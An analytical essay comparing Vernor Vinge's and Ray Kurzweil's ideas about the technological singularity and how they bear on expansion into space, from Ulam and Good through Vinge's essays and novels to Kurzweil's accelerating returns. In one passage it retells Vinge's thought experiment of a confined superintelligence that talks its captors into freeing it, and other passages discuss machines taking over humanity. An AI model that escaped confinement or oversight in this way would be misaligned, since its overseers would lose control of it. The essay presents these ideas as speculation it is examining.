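# The technological singularity as a threshold for expansion into space: Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts compared

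## The idea of a technological singularity and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when intelligence greater than human takes over from humans in driving progress. Two American writers did much to spread the idea. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, winning the Hugo Award for best novel three times. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor who has published books on the future of machine intelligence since the late 1980s. Both placed the singularity in the first half of the twenty-first century. Vinge held that nobody living before it can foresee what comes after, but Kurzweil thinks he can foresee at least the outline, in which intelligence spreads from Earth through the rest of the universe.

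Vinge and Kurzweil's disagreement bears on whether a civilisation must develop superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses humans in every intellectual task, before it can spread beyond its home planet on a large scale. If it must, their disagreement also bears on whether anyone can say what happens afterwards.

### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value. Kurzweil gives the example y = 1/x in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is a millionth, y is a million. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows past any number, however large. At zero, y has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

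Kurzweil describes technological growth as exponential, which means that a quantity doubles at regular intervals, and in some cases the rate of doubling also speeds up exponentially. Even then the quantity is finite on every date, whereas a curve like 1/x goes to infinity on a particular date. Kurzweil concedes that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". In his account, very steep growth would look like a break in history to people whose brains have stayed as they are now.

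Physicists adopted the word for black holes. When a massive star collapses far enough, the equations of gravity (leaving quantum effects aside) give a point of zero size and infinite density at its centre, called the singularity. The event horizon, which is the surface of the black hole, surrounds this point and has a finite size. The horizon is useful as an image because no light from inside it reaches an observer outside.

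Vinge and Kurzweil draw on different parts of this picture. When Vinge first published the idea, he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, where space-time is knotted and nothing can be seen. Kurzweil prefers the horizon because it limits only what we can see, and he believes we can reason past it. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to the same book, he points out that physicists have learned a good deal about the insides of black holes without visiting one. He also cites Hawking radiation, the faint glow of particles that a black hole gives off, which he takes to carry coded information about the interior. He argues that people can likewise draw some conclusions about life after the singularity.

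Physicists reason about the inside of a black hole with equations they have tested on the outside, but nobody has a tested theory of how minds greater than human behave. Kurzweil's conclusions about such minds therefore need support beyond his comparison with black holes.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The use of the word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to the way people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

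Much later writing relies on that one sentence, though it is weak evidence of von Neumann's own wording. Ulam put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but not in this one, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's own. He also wrote the first draft in a hurry. In a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, he apologetically described it as uncorrected and blamed a deadline (Ulam, 1957). Kurzweil nonetheless prints the sentence as von Neumann's own statement, while Vinge says more carefully that Ulam paraphrased von Neumann. The phrase "essential singularity" also has a technical meaning in mathematics. It is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, unlike the singularity in 1/x. It is not known whether Ulam or von Neumann had that meaning in mind.

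Just before the remark about a singularity, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. Their conversation was about human life changing faster and faster, and Ulam's account of it does not mention thinking machines.

In 1965 Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing breaking German codes during the Second World War, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

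Good's premises establish that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a successor better than anything people could design. An explosion also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, that the gains do not dwindle, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine alone does not guarantee this. James Barrat, a filmmaker and author who researched Good's life for a book on artificial intelligence, therefore overstates the argument's strength when he calls it a simple and elegant proof in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good was also wrong about the timing, since he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

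Barrat also notes that Good never used the word "singularity". He adds that people who quote Good's most famous line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, tend to leave off the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was modest about his foresight. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

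Vinge made that passing question his central concern. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He thought that once people built a machine as intelligent as themselves, things would very soon be different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. In January 1983 he set out this idea in a column of about 900 words for the magazine Omni. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his non-fiction, describes the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the dictionary entry gives no earlier printed example.

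Space was part of the idea from that first column, where Vinge wrote that the singularity "makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". This was a practical problem for him as a working novelist. He said that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for the world to remain intelligible.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that brought the idea to a wide readership, Vinge (1993) also distinguished his view from von Neumann's. He read von Neumann as thinking of normal progress that merely gets faster. For Vinge, the creation of superhuman minds was the essence, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The difference matters for prediction because, after Vinge's singularity, forecasters would lose what they know about the inventors. As long as people make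 the inventions, however quickly, a forecaster knows something about what they want, what they fear and roughly how clever they are.

Kurzweil used the word "singularity" in the title of his 2005 book and credited von Neumann, Good and Vinge with the idea's earlier history. His definition partly returns to von Neumann's. He describes the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. Machines that improve their own design are important in his account, but he treats them as the latest stage of an acceleration that he traces through six epochs, starting with the formation of atoms.

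Whether the singularity has already happened can depend on how it is defined. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one exponential curve with no single tipping point. Someone who cares mainly about the pace of change could accept that claim. By Vinge's definition, it is true only if minds greater than human are already driving progress.

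### Three things "bottleneck" can mean

Most writers on this subject use "expansion" to mean something much larger than a base on Mars. One example is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination, so that a few launches could eventually reach many stars. Another, closer to home, is a Dyson swarm, a large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. A civilisation that uses all of its star's energy output is type II on the scale devised by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev.

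Calling the singularity a bottleneck for expansion into space could mean that expansion requires superintelligence, that many civilisations do not survive acquiring superintelligence, or that nobody can predict what happens after the singularity. People often conflate these claims, but each could be true without the others.

**The capability claim** is that large-scale expansion into space becomes feasible only with superintelligence. For example, an engineer might conclude that no human team could ever design a probe able to mine, refine and assemble all its own parts, light-years from help, but that a superintelligence could. If she also believes that the superintelligence will stay safely under human direction, and is willing to forecast its route star by star, she accepts only the capability claim.

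Kurzweil comes close to her position. He expects a civilisation that remains human in character, and he thinks one can say meaningful things about it. His opening chapter, though, gives an order of events. Intelligence first comes near to "saturating" the matter and energy around it, meaning that it uses them for computation as fully as physics allows, and then it spreads outward. Even if superintelligence arrives before starships, starships may not require it. The same caution applies to Vinge's remark in his 1993 essay that even interplanetary empires now look like a "Post-Human domain". He expected superhuman minds within thirty years, too soon for people to have built an empire among the planets on their own. If he was right about the dates, such minds would exist when settlement began, whether or not anyone needed them for it.

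**The survival claim** is that a civilisation may be destroyed or replaced in passing through the singularity. Good eventually came to this view. His 1965 paper began, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 he wrote a short autobiographical note in the third person for an award from a computing society. It was not read at the ceremony, but Barrat later got a copy from Good's longtime assistant. In the note Good said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This was a rather definite forecast, not a claim that the future is unknowable, and it did not concern whether humans could reach the stars unaided.

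The survival claim also relates to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilisations are common and the absence of any sign of them. That absence would be less surprising if civilisations regularly died at this threshold, but it might remain just as surprising if machines merely replaced their makers, since the machines could still explore space.

**The prediction claim** is that what happens after the singularity cannot be foreseen from before it. Vinge stated it most bluntly in Wired in 1995, in a passage preserved by Elon University, where he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He had made the claim on its own in his 1983 Omni column, writing that the singularity made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. This limits what novelists and forecasters can do, but a reader could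 accept it and still believe that ordinary humans can build starships, or that the transition will go well.

If events after the singularity are completely unknowable, as the strict form of Vinge's prediction claim holds, then Good was not justified in 1998 in being so sure that machines would take over, and Kurzweil is not justified in being sure that intelligence will fill the universe. Vinge himself did not keep strictly to this claim. In his 1993 essay he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, added that it might not be the scariest, and imagined minds of human ability put to work as parts of larger ones. Later in the essay he pictured a golden age with immortality. He offered all of these as possibilities, but he also wrote flatly that the world after the singularity "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking".

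## Vinge's account: superhuman minds and an unpredictable future

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Although the hosts worked on flight and space, nearly all of the essay is about minds and machines. Vinge (2007) later argued for settling space in a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, in which he assumed for the sake of argument that no superhuman minds would arrive.

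### The argument of 1993

Vinge begins with four ways technology might produce intelligence greater than human. Researchers might build a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single entity. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge calls the joining of people with computers "intelligence amplification", and he thinks it is very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

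Vinge is more confident because there are several routes, any one of which would be enough. But he says the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would block all three. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe. If so, the largest computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, the singularity might never come.

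Vinge expects progress to become much faster if superhuman minds arrive. Animals adapt to problems at roughly the pace of natural selection, which tests each solution in the world itself. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would, he argues, be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. They would also design still more intelligent machines, in even less time.

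This gives a reason to expect faster progress, but Vinge does little to show that the process would sustain itself. He says only that there seems to be no reason why it would not, so the gains might still dwindle, as they might in Good's argument. Testing ideas mentally also requires knowing how the world behaves. Where nobody knows, someone has to do the experiment, and a rocket engine test takes the same time however intelligent the engineer is.

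Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it ensures that someone else gets it first. He believed the work would go on even if every government in the world were terrified of the result. But he did not examine any case in which rival states had tried to limit a technology and check on one another. His example of a ban came from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

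He also rejected the idea that built-in rules could keep a superhuman machine safe. He argued that rules strict enough for safety would make the machine less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous model. A machine of the kind Good had described would therefore not remain humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

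The human era ends in the sense that people, though they may survive, are no longer the most capable actors. In the Wired interview quoted earlier (Kelly, 1995, *Singular Visionary*), Vinge called his vision "very narrow" compared with other apocalyptic ones. He was predicting only that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to smarter ones. He also did not think people were helpless. In the essay, he compares the singularity to an avalanche that small things can set off and perhaps steer, although it may not be clear which way to push.

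### Fast minds and different minds

One proposal for keeping a superhuman machine safe was to confine it physically and let people examine its results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner, in a house with little access to the outside, while the captors think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the captors. Within a few such years, he says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

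Vinge calls a human-like mind that runs faster than a human one "weakly superhuman". He guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He gives no reason at that point, but at a millionfold speed a few weeks would amount to tens of thousands of years of experience. Later in the essay, he says that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

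Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He uses the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. A thousand years of dog life would probably not produce a single human insight. Someone would have to rewire the dog's mind before the extra speed could produce anything new. Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit a problem. Our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that change little and communicate slowly, so he doubts that they would fit such a world, even if it came about benignly.

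Vinge's claim that the future is unpredictable depends mainly on strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind might act at bewildering speed, but people could recognise its motives. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, and thought that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering the strong kind.

The capability claim also looks different for the two kinds. At a millionfold speed, a weakly superhuman engineer could do a thousand years of design work in about nine hours, but human engineers could in principle do the same work in a thousand years. If building starships takes only a great deal of human-like thought, superintelligence would save time but would not be necessary. It would be necessary only if starships required ideas that no amount of human thinking could reach, just as human insights are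 beyond the accelerated dog. Vinge's essay gives no example of such an engineering problem.

### Goldfish, bacteria and the Cambrian explosion

Vinge used comparisons with animals to explain why the world after the singularity would be unintelligible. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from around 2011, he imagined bringing Mark Twain to the present in a time machine. Twain would understand the modern world in a day or two and would probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People can likewise come to understand ordinary inventions, even surprising ones, but Vinge thought they could no more understand a world with superhuman minds than a goldfish could understand ours.

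The goldfish comparison shows that one creature can live in a world made by another and be unable to understand it. It doesn't show that people would be as unable to understand a superintelligence, because people can already describe a mind unlike their own and reason about what it might want, which no goldfish can do. Vinge also repeated an objection from a friend in robotics, who said the future would be intelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. Vinge agreed that people who had amplified their own intelligence would understand what was happening. His claim therefore applies only to people who have not done so, including everyone making forecasts now.

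How frightening the future looks also depends on the comparison chosen, and the way humans treat animals gives people much to fear. Vinge (1996) offered two gentler models in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*. Bacteria compete, but they also pass genes to one another across a very broad range of types, so even the losers contribute to later solutions. Corporations compete too, but when one fails, very few of its people die and much of what they knew stays in use. Vinge expected networked minds with weak boundaries to behave more like bacteria and corporations than like predators.

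In notes for a talk to an artificial intelligence conference, Vinge (2010) changed the comparison again. He still saw the rise of humans as the most recent event of the same kind, but he now thought the Cambrian explosion might be a closer match. In that event, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years. The comparison suggested many new kinds of mind developing at once, rather than a single species surpassing the others as humans did.

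All of these things happened, so each comparison describes a way new forms of life or organisation can relate to old ones. Vinge gives reasons for preferring one comparison to another, such as the low barriers between networked machines, but those reasons are guesses about what superhuman minds will be like. The comparisons can add to the list of possible outcomes, but they do not show that any one of them is likely.

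### The danger of a fast transition

Vinge worried less about superhuman minds themselves than about how suddenly they might appear. In notes for the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than a hundred hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, but he called a hard one a "Very Bad Thing" because it would resemble a natural disaster and quite possibly leave no room for planning. He imagined a hard takeoff starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of a military arms race.

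The case for such speed is thin. Vinge gives two grounds for it in a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the Singularity*. The first is malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and the second is again the rise of humans, who could change the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals. The worm shows how fast a finished program can copy itself, but the copies did not become more intelligent. Humans did outpace other animals, but over thousands of years, so their example supports a large difference in speed but gives little indication of whether the next change would take hours or decades.

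He also doubted that superhuman machines would want to exterminate people. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his 2007 talk, he thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since people can function without massive connectivity. Asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us, he said, "About four hours." In 2010 he developed the backup argument, arguing that higher forms of life depend on lower ones and that machines may never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things. Even machines that did not depend on us could suffer a disaster, so they would have reason to want ordinary humans around.

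The argument gives machines a reason to keep some people alive, but perhaps only a small number, and not necessarily in positions of power. It also depends on the machines planning sensibly for their own survival, though Vinge said we could not predict how such minds would behave. He took the survival claim seriously, but he regarded destruction as a risk that people could increase or reduce. In Ottinger (2011), *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, he told an interviewer that people could influence the outcome because the run-up to the event is knowable, even though its consequences are not.

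Vinge suggested encouraging public work on intelligence amplification, so that researchers and many other people could keep up with events. He admitted that this had a difficulty too, since a friend had pointed out that humans carry the results of millions of years of violent evolution, and that a machine designed from scratch might be less inclined to destroy than a person with superhuman powers.

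### Three futures without a singularity

The Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking on a scale of thousands of years, invited Vinge to speak in its seminar series in February 2007. The invitation was awkward because he thought a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical. He told the audience that events beyond it are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but in this talk he asked what would happen if it never came.

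Vinge blamed the failure on software. In this scenario hardware keeps improving for a while, but programmers never learn to use it properly, and large projects fail so badly that their backers withdraw. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same moment. Customers then stop wanting faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and research that depended on new computers stalls. No one ever builds strong artificial intelligence or machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their care homes, asking where the singularity was.

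To show what might follow, Vinge drew graphs covering about 50,000 years into the past and the same into the future. According to the Long Now Foundation, they plot the most powerful single energy source under human control against the size of the population. The line begins at 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people, passes a megawatt and a billion people in the age of steam, and reaches 13 gigawatts for the largest power plants of his own day. He extended the line from there in three ways.

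He called the first "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. Environmental stress, which a singularity might have cured, drives nations back into nuclear confrontation. The weapons go off in one "bad afternoon", and the survivors fall back to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge thought people had forgotten how close the world came to nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when governments might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days.

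In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully to about three billion, and education and good communication allow people to behave more wisely than their elites. Vinge wanted this to include research into extending human life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about the distant future, and in time some of them would remember the distant past. Even without a singularity, he thought it reasonable that the species would become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

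The third future, "The Wheel of Time", is a long series of disasters and recoveries. Vinge thought it the most probable of the three. Civilisation collapses or falters, then people rebuild with help from archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost programs. He conceded that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such collapses would be, except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth.

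Vinge gave no calculation for the ranking. He had explained his method in an April 2005 talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Vinge (2005) told them not to trust a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He advised them to work out a variety of credible scenarios, watch for symptoms of each, and admit that even this does not cover every surprise. A scenario can show that a set of assumptions is consistent and what would follow from them. Its likelihood is still a matter of judgement, and "most probable" here means that Vinge found this scenario easier to believe than the other two.

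### Why Vinge wanted settlements off Earth

All three futures leave humanity on a single planet, where one sufficiently large disaster would kill everyone. In the 2007 talk, Vinge called self-sufficient settlements off Earth the best hope for long-term survival. Settlers who could live without supplies from Earth would survive a disaster there.

His second, less familiar reason was that there has been only one human history to learn from. As a result, nobody knows how dangerous nuclear deterrence is, how fast a civilisation can recover from collapse, or what a society of very old but youthful people would be like. Doctors could not judge the effects of diet and exercise from a single life either, so they followed thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades. Vinge imagined dozens, hundreds or even thousands of separate human histories around different stars, sharing their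 experience by radio over the centuries. He noted that 1980s technology would be enough for the radio network.

Some people objected that the solar system has nowhere else fit for a human civilisation and that the stars are too far away. Vinge replied that civilisations in the asteroid belt might have more potential for wealth than those on planets, and that over many thousands of years "the stars are NOT too far", even at relatively low speeds. He took more seriously the objection that cheap access to space is dangerous, because a heavy object moving at orbital speed could carry enough energy to do as much damage as a powerful weapon. He accepted this short-term risk, which he hoped would be small, in return for greater safety later.

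Vinge said "the real bottleneck" was lifting payloads the first few hundred kilometres, from the Earth's surface into orbit. This cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram and had not become cheaper since about 1980. High prices kept payloads small and meant that equipment had to be far more compact and reliable than ordinary commercial goods, which made it enormously expensive too. He urged people to reject any major programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut the launch price at least tenfold. He was more confident about travel beyond orbit. He thought several methods of propulsion looked feasible and might make the inner solar system about as accessible, economically, as distant parts of the Earth were to Europeans in the eighteenth century.

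Vinge suggested lowering launch costs through prizes, more basic research at NASA, and a promise from governments or large companies to buy a fixed tonnage of launches each year from anyone who met a given price. He feared that a military arms race was the most likely way for costs to fall. Human institutions have done all of these things before, and none of them requires a superhuman mind. The scenario even excludes strong artificial intelligence and molecular assembly, two technologies that enthusiasts for space settlement often count on.

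In a note for anyone who came across the talk out of context, Vinge explained that he was not proposing settlement as an alternative to the singularity or as a way of evading it. Settlement would probably matter after a singularity too, he wrote, "but embedded in inconceivabilities". Here he goes a little beyond strict unpredictability, since he is predicting what would probably be important to minds whose aims he thought we could not imagine.

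### The novels

Vinge faced the same difficulty as a novelist. In his 1983 Omni column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints in part, he wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers". Ten years later he wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to lie beyond that wall, and now even interplanetary ones did. To put human characters in a distant future, a novelist had to explain why superhuman minds had not taken over, and Vinge tried several explanations.

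In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the human characters missed the singularity. Walton (2009) explains in *Murder in deep time* that people in the novel can shut themselves inside "bobbles", impenetrable mirrored spheres in which time stops. At some point everyone outside a bobble disappears in the singularity. Those inside come out to an almost empty Earth, which the SF Encyclopedia entry *Vinge, Vernor* compares to an abandoned playground. They travel forward through time in bobbles, waiting for others to emerge until there are enough people for a community. They have a far future because they skipped the years in which everyone else became something different.

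*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of physics instead. Its galaxy is divided into zones that allow different levels of thought and technology. In the Unthinking Depths, not even human-level intelligence is possible. The Slow Zone, where Earth lies, allows human minds but no travel faster than light. Faster-than-light travel works in the Beyond, and superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost zone, the Transcend. Humans can therefore have an interstellar civilisation in the Beyond while superintelligence exists elsewhere. The villain, an ancient power called the Blight, lives near the border of the Transcend and preys on the civilisations below it. When the humans ask another superhuman being for help, it declines because it does not want a violent conflict with the Blight, even though it dislikes what the Blight is doing.

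In Lightspeed, Vinge called the zones a "magical assumption". He said in a Gizmodo interview, *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, that the zones place the singularity elsewhere in space instead of in the future. He also said that in reality we are probably all in the Slow Zone. He probably meant that nothing travels faster than light, rather than that every feature of the Slow Zone is real, because superhuman minds are impossible there and he expected them to appear on Earth.

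*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is most closely connected to the 2007 talk, which Vinge said was the background to the novel. Its human characters travel between stars slower than light, thousands of years after progress in hardware and software has levelled off. They run programs built on layers of code from long-dead civilisations, and planetary societies rise and collapse around them. The novel shares a universe with *A Fire Upon the Deep*, so readers can attribute the absence of a singularity to the Slow Zone. Yet in his 2005 talks Vinge also used the book as an example of what might happen if Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of components on a chip, stopped holding, an explanation that requires no invented physics. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* goes further and reads the book as more about the slowdown in technology since the 1970s than about the singularity.

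In all three plots, Vinge keeps superhuman minds away from humans whenever he gives humans a long future, and human travel between the stars never depends on such minds. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, for example, people build starships without them. The singularity in his fiction threatens the human part of an interstellar history, but none of these plots requires a singularity for that history to happen.

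Novels are weak evidence about the real future, however. An author chooses the assumptions, and a story needs characters readers can follow. Even if no one can write a good novel about superhuman minds, it may still be possible to calculate how fast their ships could travel. Vinge admired Charles Stross's *Accelerando* as the most courageous attempt to follow events through a singularity. According to Vinge, Stross said that in the part set in the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like.

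### Whether Vinge thought expansion needs superintelligence

Vinge's view on whether people could predict the world after the singularity hardly changed in almost thirty years. In 2010 he asked himself whether people knew more about that world than they had in 1993, and answered no.

Vinge's view of the capability claim is harder to establish. He came closest to making it in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, where he said it was "a little hard for me to imagine a plausible pre-singularity interstellar civilization" and that writing about one realistically required almost fantastical assumptions. Taken alone, these remarks suggest that humans could not reach the stars without superhuman help, but four years later he told an audience that they could, at relatively low speeds and without strong artificial intelligence.

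The two statements fit together if the first, like his 1993 remark about interplanetary empires, is about the order of events. Crossing to another star at low speed takes centuries or more, so any civilisation that managed it would first have had ample time to build superhuman minds. The 2007 talk assumed that the singularity would not happen, which removes that objection and leaves the problems of launch costs, politics and patience. Vinge did not spell this out to Blaschke, but in the same interview he described interstellar and interplanetary empires as likely to be "post-human-era events", which supports this reading because it concerns when they would happen.

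So Vinge did not hold the capability claim for the expansion he discussed. He described human settlements in the asteroid belt and around some number of stars, in radio contact and spreading over many thousands of years. That is much larger than a base on Mars but much smaller than a Dyson swarm or a wave of self-replicating probes. He offered no engineering study even for the settlements. He was confident that the stars are within reach because so much time is available, but he left open whether people could build a ship, and a society aboard it, that would keep working for centuries.

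## Kurzweil's account: growing computation that spreads through the universe

Vinge wanted people to settle space because a single disaster on Earth could kill everyone. In Kurzweil's account, intelligence leaves the solar system because it has run short of matter to compute with. He reaches this conclusion by extrapolating the growth of computing power to the limits of physics. His account contains many more numbers than Vinge's, so a reader can check them against one another.

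### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution and technology speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. Once DNA could record which designs had worked, later steps came faster. The body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* took a few hundred thousand. Technology continued the acceleration. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, then used those computers to help design their successors.

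Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as its potential runs out, following an S-shaped curve. According to the law, people then switch to a new method and growth continues. Kurzweil counted four such switches in computing, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits built from molecules to come next.

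In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving computing as it becomes better value, so the rate of growth also rises. Kurzweil estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and about every year by its end. He calls this double exponential growth.

In an appendix, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, derives both kinds of growth. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W increases at a rate proportional to itself:

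dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, the constant k becomes k₀e^(ct), and the solution is an exponential of an exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(k₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

The derivation is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If easier discoveries come first, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power, W would grow roughly as the square of time, far slower than any exponential. If the rate were instead proportional to the square of computing power, W would go to infinity on a definite date. Kurzweil argues that making V proportional to W is conservative, because a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply each other's effects. He offers no similar argument in the appendix for the other assumption, that a given amount of computing power always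 produces new knowledge at the same rate.

The law is also hard to test outside computing. Kurzweil says that "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose, grows throughout evolution. He admits that order is difficult to measure because each case needs its own standard of success, such as survival for an animal or efficiency for a jet engine. Nobody can therefore plot the order in DNA and in a microchip on one scale. His charts of evolution show the time between milestones instead.

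### Six epochs and a second threshold

In his opening chapter, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where the most advanced information is found.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including intelligence |
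| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that includes the methods of biology | A much larger, mostly nonbiological intelligence that spreads outward |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

The singularity begins in the fifth epoch. Kurzweil expects billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells or smaller, to enter the capillaries of the brain and connect its neurons to computers. A person's biological intelligence has a more or less fixed capacity, but he expects the nonbiological part to at least double in power every year and soon do nearly all the thinking. By the end of the century, he expects the nonbiological part to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He still calls the result a human civilisation, because it grew out of people and because he thinks the urge to go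 beyond their present limits defines humans.

In the sixth epoch, this intelligence spreads from Earth to the rest of the universe. The first four epochs describe the past, and the last two are forecasts. DNA, brains and technology were each a new way of processing information, and each developed faster than the one before. The sixth epoch instead applies the methods of the fifth to more matter. Once matter is saturated with computation, better tools can no longer make it compute much faster.

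In Kurzweil's account, the singularity and expansion beyond the solar system are also separate events. He dates the singularity to 2045, when he calculates that one year's new computing power will equal a billion times all human intelligence. He could have chosen a million times, or a trillion, because computing power grows smoothly before and after that date. Expansion beyond the solar system begins at a second threshold, more than half a century later, when the civilisation has nearly used up the matter and energy nearby.

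### Growing inward

In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2002) distinguished two ways for computation to grow. It grows inward when engineers compute with finer and finer pieces of matter, and outward when they use more matter. At the time, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, while the number of chips rose by about 8 percent a year. Most of the growth was therefore inward, and Kurzweil expected that to continue until inward growth approached a physical limit.

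Kurzweil estimates the limit for a cool computer by considering an ordinary one-kilogram rock. The rock contains about 10^25 atoms, whose states could hold at least 10^27 bits. Each bit changes about 10^15 times a second, which makes 10^42 changes a second in all. These changes are random and compute nothing useful, but if engineers could organise them, the same kilogram would perform 10^42 calculations per second (cps). Kurzweil puts one human brain at 10^16 cps and ten billion brains at 10^26, so the kilogram would have ten thousand trillion times the capacity of all those brains together.

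Kurzweil relies on reversible computing to avoid most of the heat that would otherwise seem to rule this out. An ordinary computer gives off heat whenever it erases a bit. In reversible computing, each step keeps enough information for the machine to run it backward, so almost nothing needs erasing. The machine would still use energy to correct errors and send out its results.

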